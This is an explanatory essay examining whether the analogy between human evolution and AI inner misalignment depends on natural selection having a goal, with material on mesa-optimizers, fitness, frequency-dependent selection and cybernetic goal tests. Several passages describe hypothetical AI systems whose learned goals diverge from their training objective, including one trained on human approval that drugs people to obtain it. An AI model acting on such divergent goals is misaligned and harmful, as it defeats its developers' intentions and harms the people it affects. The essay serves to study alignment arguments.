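# Does the comparison between human evolution and AI misalignment require natural selection to have a goal?

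## What is the argument from human evolution, and where does a goal enter it?

The argument from human evolution uses a comparison with natural selection to explain a risk of artificial intelligence. Natural selection shaped humans by preserving whatever left more copies of its genes, yet most people do not care about copying genes. They care about food, sex, friends, status and their children, and many use contraception. Developers now shape AI systems by a different automatic process, which preserves whatever scores well on a numerical measure. On this argument, those systems may also end up caring about something other than the measure.

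In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the optimist has been hearing the comparison with human evolution for fifteen years when her opponent brings it up. Some critics reply that natural selection has no goal, so humans never departed from one. Whether that reply matters depends on how the argument uses natural selection.

### Selection and training

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how many copies they leave. For example, two variants of a gene might start out equally common in a population of moths. If each copy of the first leaves three copies in the next generation, on average, and each copy of the second leaves four, the second variant will make up about 88% of the total after seven generations. The difference in copying is enough to produce this change, without anyone comparing the variants or choosing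 between them.

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well a gene spreads, or how well an organism spreads its genes, counting effects on relatives who share them. A woman passes a given gene to each of her children with probability one half, and each child of her full sister inherits the same gene with probability one quarter. Suppose the gene leads her to have one fewer child, and her help then lets her sister raise three more. On average, the gene loses half a copy and gains three quarters of one, so it spreads even though she had fewer children.

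On the AI side, a neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large store of numbers, its weights, which start out random. The loss is the number, computed from a model's outputs, that training pushes down. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the training method that repeatedly nudges a network's weights in the direction that lowers its loss on a sample of data. For each weight w the rule is

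new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Imagine a network with one weight, which multiplies its input. With a weight of 1 and an input of 2 the output is 2. If the right answer is 6 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so a larger weight would mean a smaller loss. With η at 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. Training a large model means doing this to billions of weights at once, over and over.

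Fitness and loss can both be called criteria. A criterion here is whatever property determines which variants or weight changes a process keeps, whether or not anything represents or wants that property. Inner misalignment is then a mismatch between the criterion by which a process selected or trained a system and the goals the system ends up with.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) worked this idea out in detail. It separates a system's "purpose", which is what something else optimized it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in, but it has no goal. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.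 A training algorithm fits this definition, and the paper calls it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote down.

Their toy example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors and is trained in mazes where every door is red. During training, an agent that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things. Observers can tell which of the two it learned to seek only by placing it among blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

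### The argument in steps

Assembled from its main statements, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans, and its criterion was inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans who resulted have goals of their own and make plans to reach them.
3. Fitness is not among those goals. They are goals whose pursuit used to go together with high fitness.
4. Once humans had new technology and new surroundings, pursuing those goals and having high fitness came apart.
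5. Developers produce AI systems by gradient descent, which resembles natural selection in the respect that mattered: an outer process adjusts a system by a criterion, and nobody writes the system's goals into it directly.
6. So an AI system that has goals may have goals other than low loss, and the difference may show only when the system has more power or works in new surroundings.
7. Developers chose the loss because they wanted something from the system. If its goals differ from what they wanted, and it is capable enough, the outcome may be disastrous.

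For the second and third steps, Hubinger and colleagues contrast humans with plants. Plants only carry out heuristics that selection has already filtered, whereas human brains run goal-directed searches, which let humans do things as novel as building computers. The objective of those searches is not fitness, so the novel behaviour they produce can be very bad for fitness. They suggest the decision not to have children as a possible example. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), explains that apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, as they were unable to reason about fitness. When their descendants became able to, they did not adopt fitness as their motive, and they invented condoms.

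An obvious objection is that many people want children. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, respectively president and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answer it on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A lot of people want kids*, they imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents all illness, lengthens healthy life and leaves the personality unchanged. They expect that many parents would be thrilled to have it for their children. If so, those parents loved their children rather than the genes. The third and fourth steps of the argument depend on this reading, though critics dispute whether humans have departed from fitness at all.

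The book's fourth chapter uses food as an example. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) recounts it, prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection favoured a liking for the taste of sugar, and people now satisfy that liking with sucralose, which contains no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described the general pattern, in which a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one after a technological upgrade.

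In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky emphasises the timing. He estimates that farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year run of modern human intelligence, and that even farming did not immediately break the link between human behaviour and fitness. That happened later, when technology advanced very quickly by the standards of selection and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together. If AI follows the same course, good behaviour early on is poor evidence of good behaviour later.

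The fifth step maps natural selection onto gradient descent, fitness onto loss and humans onto trained models. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay even calls fitness an "outer loss function". The book acknowledges that the two processes differ, and *Resources for Chapter 4*, another page on its site, lists the difference among the questions the chapter answers. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* proposes a different mapping, in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write for training a model, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained model. This mapping fits the fact that selection does not adjust the connections in an individual brain, while gradient descent changes a network's weights directly. It considerably weakens the fifth step. It also puts the engineers in the place of selection, and engineers,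 unlike selection, uncontroversially have goals.

### Three strengths

People who cite human evolution in this connection are often making claims of very different size.

The smallest claim is that selection on X can produce something that does not want X. This is an existence claim, so one case is enough to establish it, and the human case will do if the first three steps are right. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they offer evolution partly as an existence proof. Hardly anyone objects. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a hostile critique, explicitly accepts the weak form. In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist says he has refuted the idea that training on a reward always produces a system that pursues the reward, and the optimist replies that this sounds like a really dumb idea. The existence proof is still useful because it blocks the inference from "we trained it for helpfulness"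 to "it wants to be helpful", though it does not show how often that inference fails. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay uses the human case to reject whole categories of proposals that rely on the inference.

A second use of the human case is to help people notice mechanisms. In the same footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call evolution "an evocative analogy" that explains the key concepts, but they warn that it will not survive intense scrutiny and refer readers to more careful arguments later in the paper. The analogy might help someone notice three specific mechanisms. Several goals can fit the same training record, as doors and red things did. A system that gains new options can satisfy a goal in ways that were not open to it before, as with sucralose. And a process may settle a system's motives before the system can understand the criterion, which is Soares's point about apes. Anyone can then look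 for these mechanisms in AI training itself, without relying on evolution.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also objects to this use, arguing that if the analogy is too loose to be evidence about AI, any understanding it gives people of how AI will behave is illusory. This objection seems right when someone uses the analogy to spread a prediction it cannot support. It is weaker when someone gets a hypothesis from the analogy and then tests it, because the source of a hypothesis doesn't affect whether it passes the test.

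The largest claim is a forecast that AI systems will diverge badly from what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it, separately in 2022 and together in the book. In AI Frontiers' account of the chapter, a system whose training rewarded human expressions of approval might find, once it had more power, that drugging people was the best way to produce them. *A lot of people want kids* predicts that if AIs care about friendliness in the way humans care about genetic fitness, they will eventually invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to fitness.

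The human case cannot support the forecast alone, and its defenders do not rely on it alone. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay describes human evolution as "the only case we know about" and adds theoretical reasons to expect a repetition. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they produce failed predictions, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the training cases and diverges elsewhere. Soares similarly argues that many kinds of training push a system towards the same effective ways of thinking but leave open what the system uses them for. Both conclude that capabilities will generalize further than alignment. The forecast therefore depends mostly on this theory and on the similarity between selection and gradient descent. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* disputes this similarity. She says that selection responds only to how many copies a gene leaves, whereas developers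 can supervise a model's behaviour in as much detail as they like. She also thinks that observers of early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex and sugar, in which case people can predict the outcome of a training process and plan for it.

### Three places for a goal

Goals come up at three points in all this, and the wording often runs them together.

| Place for a goal | Human case | AI case | Wording in Hubinger and colleagues |
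|---|---|---|---|
| The process | Natural selection | Gradient descent | "evolution's objective"; "base objective" |
| The product | Humans | A trained model, if it has goals | "mesa-objective" |
| People who want something from the product | No obvious occupant | Developers and users | "the intended goal of the programmers" |

Writers on both sides of the argument describe natural selection as if it had a goal. In an early essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing, Yudkowsky imagined an Evolution Fairy who was obsessed with fitness and would have preferred creatures that shared the obsession. His later MIRI essay speaks of an "outer-optimization goal". On the opposing side, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* credits evolution with a utility function to argue that humans served it well. This may be only a manner of speaking. Soares writes that selection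 arrived at general intelligence with "no understanding, foresight, or steering", and in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* he and Yudkowsky deny that selection ever understood intelligence. Hubinger and colleagues define a base objective as whatever criterion the base optimizer selects by. But their definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and nothing in nature represents fitness for selection to consult. So when they call evolution a base optimizer, they are either speaking loosely or assuming more than they have shown.

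The claim that the product has goals is better supported. Humans do want things, and the second and third steps of the argument would fail if they did not. The claim about AI is conditional, because a trained model may be more like the plant than the person.

Developers enter the argument only in the seventh step. They choose a loss in the hope of realizing their intentions, and they may choose badly. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the loss and the developers' intentions the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the loss and the model's own goals the inner alignment problem. Human evolution offers a possible example of the inner gap but not of the outer one. Nobody chose fitness as a means to something they wanted, so people's use of contraception didn't frustrate any designer's intentions.

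Some statements of the argument treat natural selection as having a goal, without comment. *A lot of people want kids* says that the prospect of people trading away their genomes "doesn't look good for natural selection in the long run", as though selection could be worse off. In its comparison with friendliness, the same page matches genetic fitness with what humans would wish for from an AI, so fitness has to be both the criterion of a process and something somebody wanted. The version that *The Evolution Argument Sucks* presents in order to attack also pairs the "goal" of evolution with the goal people have for their AIs, and it leaves out the training loss.

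In the seven steps, selection has a criterion but no goal. Some uses of the argument may need more than a criterion. Whose goals does each version of the argument, from weakest to strongest, rely on: the process's, the product's, or those of the people who want something from the product?

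## Why do critics say that selection has no goal to defect from?

The simplest form of the objection is that natural selection is only a pattern in who leaves descendants, so people who use contraception are not defecting from anyone's goal.

Most defenders of the argument from human evolution could agree with all of that, since selection has a criterion but no wishes in the seven steps. Some critics also dispute the criterion. They claim that selection doesn't select for fitness, or that whatever it does select for keeps changing, or that nature contains no stated objective for selection to follow. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a process might keep the same criterion for a billion years without anyone writing it down, while a committee might change its written criterion every week.

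### Fitness as a measurement

The writer Kaj Sotala argues that "evolution optimized humans for fitness" is a technically incorrect shorthand. Selection favours particular traits, such as thick fur or concern for one's children. Fitness is a number that biologists calculate to measure how strongly selection favours a trait.

His example is a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Suppose each moth has two copies of a gene that affects colour, and each copy is either light or dark. The breeder starts with 100 moths: 36 with two light copies, 48 with one of each and 16 with two dark copies. Light copies therefore make up 120 of the 200, a frequency of 0.6. All the moths with two light copies look pale enough to the breeder, as do three quarters of the mixed moths and half of those with two dark copies, since other genes or the environment may also affect colour. The breeder lets only these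 80 moths breed. If each contributes 100 eggs or sperm, and each egg or sperm carries one of the parent's two copies at random, the average result is as follows.

| Copies carried | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

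The light version now has a frequency of 5,400/8,000, or 0.675. Its fitness is the number of copies passed on for each copy at the start, which is 5,400/120 = 45. The dark version's fitness is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The population's average fitness also rises. If the moths mate at random and the breeder keeps the same standards, about 84 in every 100 of the next generation will get to breed, up from 80.

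Even so, Sotala says it would be strange to describe the breeder as optimizing for fitness, because the breeder was looking at wings. The figures 45 and 32.5 measure how much the breeder's preference favoured one version of the gene over the other. If the breeder had preferred dark moths to the same degree, the dark version would have had 42.5 and the light one 30. Whatever the breeder picks is by definition the fittest. Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds that eat the moths they can see, and points out that the equations stay the same. He concludes that natural selection was also selecting for a colour, or more abstractly for a colour that fits the surroundings.

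This last step is doubtful. The breeder chose a colour first, and that choice determined the fitnesses. In the wild, which colour is favoured depends on which one helps an animal survive and breed. Dark peppered moths became common in English cities when factory soot blackened the surroundings and made them harder for birds to see, and light moths came back when the pollution fell. Someone who asked which colour helped a moth survive and breed would have got both changes right, while someone who thought that selection was simply "for lightness" would have got the first wrong. That seems a good reason to treat survival and reproduction as the criterion, and colour as something that met it for a while. Sotala's example does show that selection includes no extra step at which anything consults fitness, since birds respond to wings, just as the breeder does.

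If selection was for traits, the natural question is whether humans still have those traits, and Sotala thinks they mostly do. Selection produced desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, along with many other desires, and people weigh these differently in different circumstances. Limiting the number of children is also not new. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy, in fieldwork among Ayoreo foragers in Bolivia in the 1980s, found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have fewer of them than farmers, who can put them to work. Sotala also cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. On this account, modern people are still acting on the desires that selection produced and have not defected from anything.

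Sperm banks are a hard case for this account. A man who donates persistently can father far more children than he could raise, with little effort, yet hardly any men try. Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured donating to them. That is true, but a defender of the evolution argument can accept it, because the argument's fourth step says that people's drives stayed the same while the results of acting on them changed. When a critic pressed him on this, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument. He accepts that a system trained to do something in one context may depart from it by some unknown amount in a new context. He rejects the stronger claim that human history shows the departure will be catastrophic by default. If anything, he thinks a developer who keeps the training criterion constant should expect an AI to stick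 to it better than humans stuck to fitness, though he is wary of drawing much from the analogy in either direction.

### Winners that lower the average

With the peppered moths, something outside the population changed which colour did better. In frequency-dependent selection, the change comes from within the population, because a trait's success depends on how common it is. Sotala takes two examples of this from Futuyma and Kirkpatrick's textbook *Evolution*.

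The first begins with fruit bushes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each bush on a hillside leaves ten offspring. One bush then evolves a trunk, shades its neighbours and gets more of the water, so it leaves twelve while they leave seven. Its descendants spread until trees cover the hillside. Now the trees shade one another, and each still has to spend energy on its trunk, so each leaves six. A bush that appeared now would get hardly any light and leave two, so the trees remain. At every stage the variant that left more copies than its neighbours became more common, but average fitness fell from ten to six.

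The second example is a cycle. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills other bacteria, together with an antidote that protects them from it. Making either one uses energy. While toxin-makers are rare, they still come out ahead because they kill their competitors. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin kills nothing, and bacteria that stop making it do better. When toxin-makers have become rare, the antidote wastes energy too, and selection removes it. Bacteria with both toxin and antidote can then spread again, because the rest of the population has no defence.

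This can happen even though the fundamental theorem of natural selection implies that selection raises a population's mean fitness. Futuyma and Kirkpatrick explain that the theorem's assumptions never hold exactly in nature, and that frequency dependence is an important case in which they fail. Even where the theorem is a good approximation, environmental changes and harmful mutations keep undoing the gains. J. B. S. Haldane pointed out in 1932 that no general principle stops adaptive evolution from harming a population, according to *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory*, which also uses the example of plants that grow tall to overtop each other. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) write that several more recent works have found that evolution rarely optimizes populations or larger systems such as ecosystems.

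So it is a mistake to picture selection as moving a species towards a peak of fitness that humans later left. How much this weakens the argument from evolution depends on what its defenders mean by fitness. If they mean the average number of offspring in a population, trees are a counterexample. If they mean that selection keeps whatever leaves more copies than the alternatives present at the time, trees and toxins are both examples. The first step of the argument requires only the second meaning.

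### No written objective

Stephen Fowler makes a more systematic case in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as “optimisers”*. Hubinger and colleagues count evolution as an optimizer, but Fowler argues, for three reasons, that it doesn't meet their own definition.

Fowler labels the first reason weak, which seems about right. When a person designs a bottle cap, the system that optimizes is separate from the thing it optimizes, but nobody can point to a separate entity called evolution. If the system is said to optimize itself, then it is something like all the matter on the surface of the Earth. A commenter replied that some optimization processes have an orchestrator and some do not, and doubted that anyone's argument about AI depended on the difference.

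His second reason is that evolution lacks the explicit objective that the definition requires, meaning a criterion written down or computed somewhere in the system that does the optimizing. A programmer who trains a model can at least point to the code for the loss. Fowler is right that selection does not fit the definition, but whether the definition is a good one is less clear. The same commenter offered a counterexample, a single line of code that replaces y with

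y × (1.5 − x·y²/2)

each time it runs. With x at 4 and y starting at 0.4, the successive values of y are 0.472, 0.498 and 0.49998. They are closing in on 0.5, which is 1/√x. Running the line repeatedly shrinks the gap between x and 1/y², so it optimizes in a perfectly ordinary sense, but that gap appears nowhere in the code. The programmer went straight to the update and left the objective out.

Why would Hubinger and colleagues have asked for an explicit objective at all? The commenter's guess is that they wanted to keep out rocks. Any trained model, and any rock, is the best possible answer to some question, if one may choose a function that equals 1 for exactly that object and 0 for everything else. A milder requirement would do the same work: an observer should be able to read the objective off the mechanism fairly directly, without first running the whole process to see where it ends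 up. Selection fares much better on this version. Anyone who understands inheritance can tell in advance that variants which leave more copies will spread, though not which variants those will be. (Whether selection also behaves as goal-directed things behave is a matter for formal tests, which need no written objective.)

### Going in circles

Fowler's third reason is that evolution is not "conservative", a term he takes from physics. A map can have an arrow at every point showing which way a ball would be pushed from there. The field of arrows is conservative if a single landscape could account for all of them, with each arrow pointing straight downhill and its length giving the steepness. One can then rank all the points by height. With plenty of friction, a ball released anywhere rolls downhill until it stops in a hollow.

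Fowler contrasts this with the Lazy River, a ride at his local theme park. Underwater fans keep water moving around a level, circular channel, so a ball dropped in will go round indefinitely. Someone could describe the ball as rolling downhill over any short stretch. But over a full circuit, that description would imply that the ball went downhill the whole way and ended at the height where it started, as in Escher's drawing of an impossible waterfall.

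The same reasoning works upside down for a quantity that selection is supposed to increase. Write the state of a population as x, and suppose that selection always moves it straight up the slope of some quantity h:

dx/dt = ∇h(x)

Then h changes at the rate |∇h|², which is positive whenever the population is changing. If the population went round a loop and returned to its first state, h would have risen throughout, but it would also have to equal its starting value, because it depends only on the state. This is impossible, so no single quantity can always increase as a population evolves in a loop. Fowler concludes that such a population has no underlying goal that it is optimizing towards.

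As evidence that such loops occur, he cites the side-blotched lizard of the western United States. Males in some populations have orange, blue or yellow throats. According to The New York Times (2026), orange males fight for territory and guard as many as six females, blue males guard one or two, and yellow males hold no territory and try to mate in secret with females that others are guarding. Orange males take females from blue ones, blue males usually chase yellow ones away, and yellow males get past orange ones, who have too much ground to watch. Each colour does well when the colour it beats is common, as in rock-paper-scissors. The biologist Barry Sinervo followed the lizards for years and found that orange was the most common for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, then orange again.

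Later work supports the cycle but makes it weaker evidence for an endless loop. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, fitted a model of selection to long annual counts from one natural population and three others that they had started with different mixtures of colours. Their estimates confirmed which colour beats which, and the model reproduced the swings of four to five years seen in the field. They also found that each colour does worst when surrounded by its own kind. In their model, this pulls the population strongly towards a steady mixture of the three, where it would stay if weather and chance did not disturb it.

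Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, then found that the lizards have two relevant gene variants, not the three that biologists had assumed for decades. Orange males carry two copies of one variant. Nearly all blue and yellow males carry at least one copy of the other, and the researchers think these males turn blue if they get a territory and yellow if they don't. Only some versions of their new model produce cycles. In one of those versions, a cycle lasts six generations, fairly close to the five years observed in nature. A cycle in the older three-variant model lasted 44 generations.

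The difference between a loop and a spiral matters for Fowler's conclusion. If a population spirals in towards a steady mixture, its closeness to that mixture, suitably measured, always increases, even though the arrows on the map are not conservative in the physicist's sense. But nobody would have called closeness to a particular blend of throat colours the goal of natural selection, and it is not the same as average fitness. So even if the lizards' cycles would die down when left alone, Fowler is right that they do not steadily increase any quantity that biologists could have named beforehand.

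His point has a more general version in the mathematics of evolution. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) concluded in *When does evolution optimize?* that a pure optimization approach works only when the feedback between organisms and their environment is particularly simple. Roughly, each type of organism must have one score, and the environment must only set the score a type has to beat to spread. Rock-paper-scissors rules this out because orange would have to score above blue, blue above yellow, and yellow above orange.

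### The reply from self-play

Fowler's commenter responded with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so a tactic that beat an early version might lose to a later one, but the objective in chess was always checkmate. The commenter suggested that evolution's objective could likewise always be inclusive genetic fitness, even as the traits that serve it change.

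Fowler replied that the example had made him substantially less confident in his argument. He wrote that any reasonable definition of optimization should include AlphaZero's training, and that he could see no fundamental reason why similar training on another game could not get stuck in a loop. The one difference he could still find was that the rules for checkmate are stored in the program, where someone could change them, and nothing in an environment corresponds to that. This difference relies on his second reason, and his third no longer distinguishes evolution from machine learning.

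A stable criterion stays the same throughout a process and does not depend on what the process has produced so far. Checkmate is a stable criterion for a chess program, but "plays the opening that currently wins most often" is not, because the program's own progress changes which opening that is. "Leaves more copies than its rivals" seems stable in the way checkmate is, while "has a trunk" and "makes the toxin" seem more like the opening. A critic who lists traits that selection has favoured and then dropped has shown that no trait is the criterion, but not that selection has no criterion.

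Sotala was not persuaded by the same reply when Go was the example. He compared bacteria that gain a toxin and later lose it to a Go program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and then rewarded for losing. This comparison seems wrong, because making a toxin is a means of leaving copies, while losing is not a means of winning. Sotala anticipated that objection, and his answer to it is better. In Go, the rewards push the program steadily towards one kind of result, which it can aim at from the beginning. Selection instead gave humans a collection of drives, some closely connected with having children and others, such as the wish to make art, hardly connected at all. This difference between people and a Go program is real, but it concerns the goals that the process produced, so one can accept it and still hold that the criterion never changed.

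Fowler also points out that some machine learning is more like evolution than like chess. When human raters judge a model's answers, the criterion is in the raters' heads. He imagines raters who tire of whatever they have just read, so they prefer something lighter after dense scientific prose and something more formal after light prose. A model trained on their ratings could keep alternating between the two styles. Another commenter mentions a known failure in systems where one network makes fakes and a second learns to detect them. As each adapts to the other, they can end up cycling through the same few outputs.

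### Objections that allow selection a goal

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (January 2026) treats the missing goal as the obvious flaw in the argument but largely doesn't pursue it. It says a reader can imagine a goal for evolution, or substitute a loss function, and "fundamentally there is no issue here". The post's other objections would apply even if selection really had a goal.

One objection concerns what the goal would be. People who ask whether humans care about their genes often have DNA molecules in mind, as in the imagined treatment that replaces a child's DNA with other machinery. But selection works on units of inheritance, whatever they are made of. An animal could carry several spare copies of its genome in every cell, using very few extra resources, and be no fitter for having more DNA. If the new machinery passed on the family's traits as DNA does, parents who chose the treatment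 would have given up nothing that selection ever favoured. This is a good objection to that thought experiment, but it does not apply to contraception, since people without children do not pass on their traits through either DNA or the new machinery.

The post also argues that most humans are at least partly aligned with spreading their genes, because they want people like them to exist in the future. It suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, if it had kept people from building the industrial civilization that let the population grow. A commenter thought this last idea was impossible to define, let alone measure. The commenter added that births are easy to measure, and that by that standard humans do much better than chance but much worse than they could. Whether that counts as misaligned is a matter of interpretation.

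A more damaging objection is that selection shapes a genome, whereas training adjusts a network directly. It may be impossible for a genome to reliably make every adult, in any environment, want something as abstract as the spread of genes. Brains that want this are clearly possible, since a person could decide to. On this view, the failure of genomes to specify a goal is weak evidence about whether training can instil one.

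Finally, the post questions why anyone would still reason from evolution when researchers can now train models and observe how they behave on inputs unlike those they were trained on. It holds that even poor evidence of this kind is much better than the analogy. In 2005, on this view, a broad analogy may have been a reasonable part of anyone's best guess about AI. Similarly, the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people is some guide to a war that has not started, but it is no way to estimate casualties once a war is under way and there are reports from it.

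## Does natural selection pass the cybernetic tests of goal-directedness?

Nothing in nature represents fitness in a form that selection could use, but selection might still behave like something with a goal. People readily say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, even though it has no mind. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, produced tests that ascribe goals in this way, based only on behaviour and feedback. Natural selection passes some of these tests, but the result depends on whether the goal is ascribed to a population whose average traits are changing or to selection itself, with fitness as its aim.

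### What the tests require

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified an object's behaviour by its inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, as a swimming fish does but a thrown stone does not. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to something else. A torpedo that steers towards a ship meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any particular position.

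Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that purposeful behaviour generally requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. If a torpedo points ten degrees left of its target, it turns right, and at two degrees it turns less. Positive feedback would turn it further left. Negative feedback can still fail if the corrections are too strong, because the object swings past its target by more each time and eventually misses. They compared this with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

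The goal may also move, and on this account pursuing it can be purposeful with or without prediction. An amoeba follows a moving source without anticipating where it will go, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Ernest Nagel, in his 1977 lectures on teleology, relied on two signs that a system has a goal. The system shows persistence if it returns to a path towards an end state after being pushed off it, and plasticity if it reaches the same end state from many different starting points. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with Nagel's example of the water in a mammal's blood. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water, and its muscles adjust how fast they release it, until the blood is again about 90% water.

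But a marble in a bowl behaves in much the same way. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone nudges it. Nagel did not want to count the marble as goal-directed, so he added that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not determine the values of the others. The kidneys and the muscles satisfy this requirement, since either could change its rate without the other. The marble does not, because physics links its position to the force that pulls it back. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, explains the requirement as ruling out variables that are linked by known laws of nature.

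Okasha (2022) calls this requirement "somewhat obscure" in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Bedau considers several readings and finds a counterexample to each. If any two governing variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band passes, because air temperature alters the band's length independently of gravity. If two independent forces must pull the system back, a steel pendulum above a magnet passes. If the disturbances must be independent of the corrections, pendulums fail, but the blood also fails, because a healthy body matches its corrections to the disturbances.

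Nagel's last version allowed for any matching that the system itself brings about. He had in mind the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so cut its steam supply. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the match came from how the parts were connected. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because shattering the bowl also destroys the match between disturbance and correction.

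In his view, a marble in a bowl lacks a goal because its return to the bottom doesn't benefit anything, not because it lacks extra machinery. If an animal had an organ that worked like the marble and bowl and used it to keep its balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system.

### A population with a fixed optimum

Suppose that finches on an island eat one kind of seed, that a beak 12 mm deep is best for cracking it, and that the average beak is now 10 mm deep. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande derived the standard equation for such a case in 1976:

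change in mean trait per generation = G(θ − z)/(ω² + P)

Here z is the population's current mean trait value and θ is the optimum, the value at which an individual leaves the most offspring. P is the variance of the trait in the population, and G is the additive genetic variance, roughly the part of P that makes offspring resemble their parents. An individual with trait value x has fitness proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2ω²), so the larger ω² is, the more slowly fitness falls with distance from the optimum.

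Let P be 1 mm², ω² be 9 mm² and G be 0.5 mm². The denominator is then 10 mm², and a bird whose beak is 3 mm from the optimum has about 61% of the fitness of a bird at the optimum. Birds with deeper beaks leave more offspring, so the parents' beaks, weighted by number of offspring, average 0.2 mm deeper than the whole population's. Since G is half of P, the offspring inherit half of this difference. The mean rises by 0.1 mm, which is 5% of the 2 mm gap.

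Each generation closes 5% of the remaining gap. After t generations the gap is 0.95ᵗ of its original size, or 49% after 14 generations, 24% after 28 and 10% after 45. The gap halves in about 14 generations, however large it was at the start.

This is negative feedback. The quantity θ − z is a margin of error, and the correction shrinks as the error shrinks. If the mean were 14 mm instead of 10, the correction would be the same size in the other direction. The population cannot overshoot in this model, because the fraction of the gap it closes each generation is G/(ω² + P), which is always less than one because G is only a part of P. The behaviour is also active, since the birds power it with the food they eat. In the classification of Rosenblueth and colleagues, only active behaviour can involve negative feedback, so the marble is excluded because its behaviour is passive.

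Nothing on the island measures the error. Some birds starve and others don't, but none of them detects that the population is 2 mm short. The lack of a sensor doesn't count against the finches on this test, because Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored a system's internal construction.

The population also shows persistence. If the mean has reached 11.5 mm and a storm brings in enough shallow-beaked migrants to lower it to 11 mm, the population goes back to closing 5% of the gap in each generation. The example shows plasticity too, since populations that start at 8 mm and 16 mm approach 12 mm at the same rate.

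Flightless birds are evidence that something similar happens outside the model. Rails, ducks, pigeons and parrots have all lost flight on islands with few or no ground predators. Rails from Madagascar lost it twice on the atoll of Aldabra, once before the sea covered the atoll and once after it re-emerged. Both populations descended from the same species, so this repetition is weaker evidence of plasticity than the loss of flight in several families.

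Plasticity also depends on how one describes the end state. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, describes three ways in which plants have adapted to deserts. Cacti store water in their stems and have spines instead of leaves, other plants grow leaves only after rain, and others live for a few weeks and spend the rest of the year as seeds. These plants all reached the same end state if it is described as surviving drought, but not if it is described as a particular shape, because selection can work only with the variants that a population already has. In an environment with several optima, a lineage's starting point may determine which one it reaches.

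Selection easily meets Nagel's independence requirement, since no law of nature ties the hardness of the seeds to the variance of the beaks. Survival, mating success and fecundity, which Ayala lists as the elements of differential reproduction, could each favour deeper beaks without the others. The correction in the finches also depends on inheritance, as the steam engine's depends on its governor. If offspring stopped resembling their parents, G would be zero and the mean would stay at 10 mm however many shallow-beaked birds starved. But Bedau's counterexamples show that a pendulum or a marble can meet each of these conditions too, so meeting them does little to show that selection is goal-directed.

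### When the optimum moves

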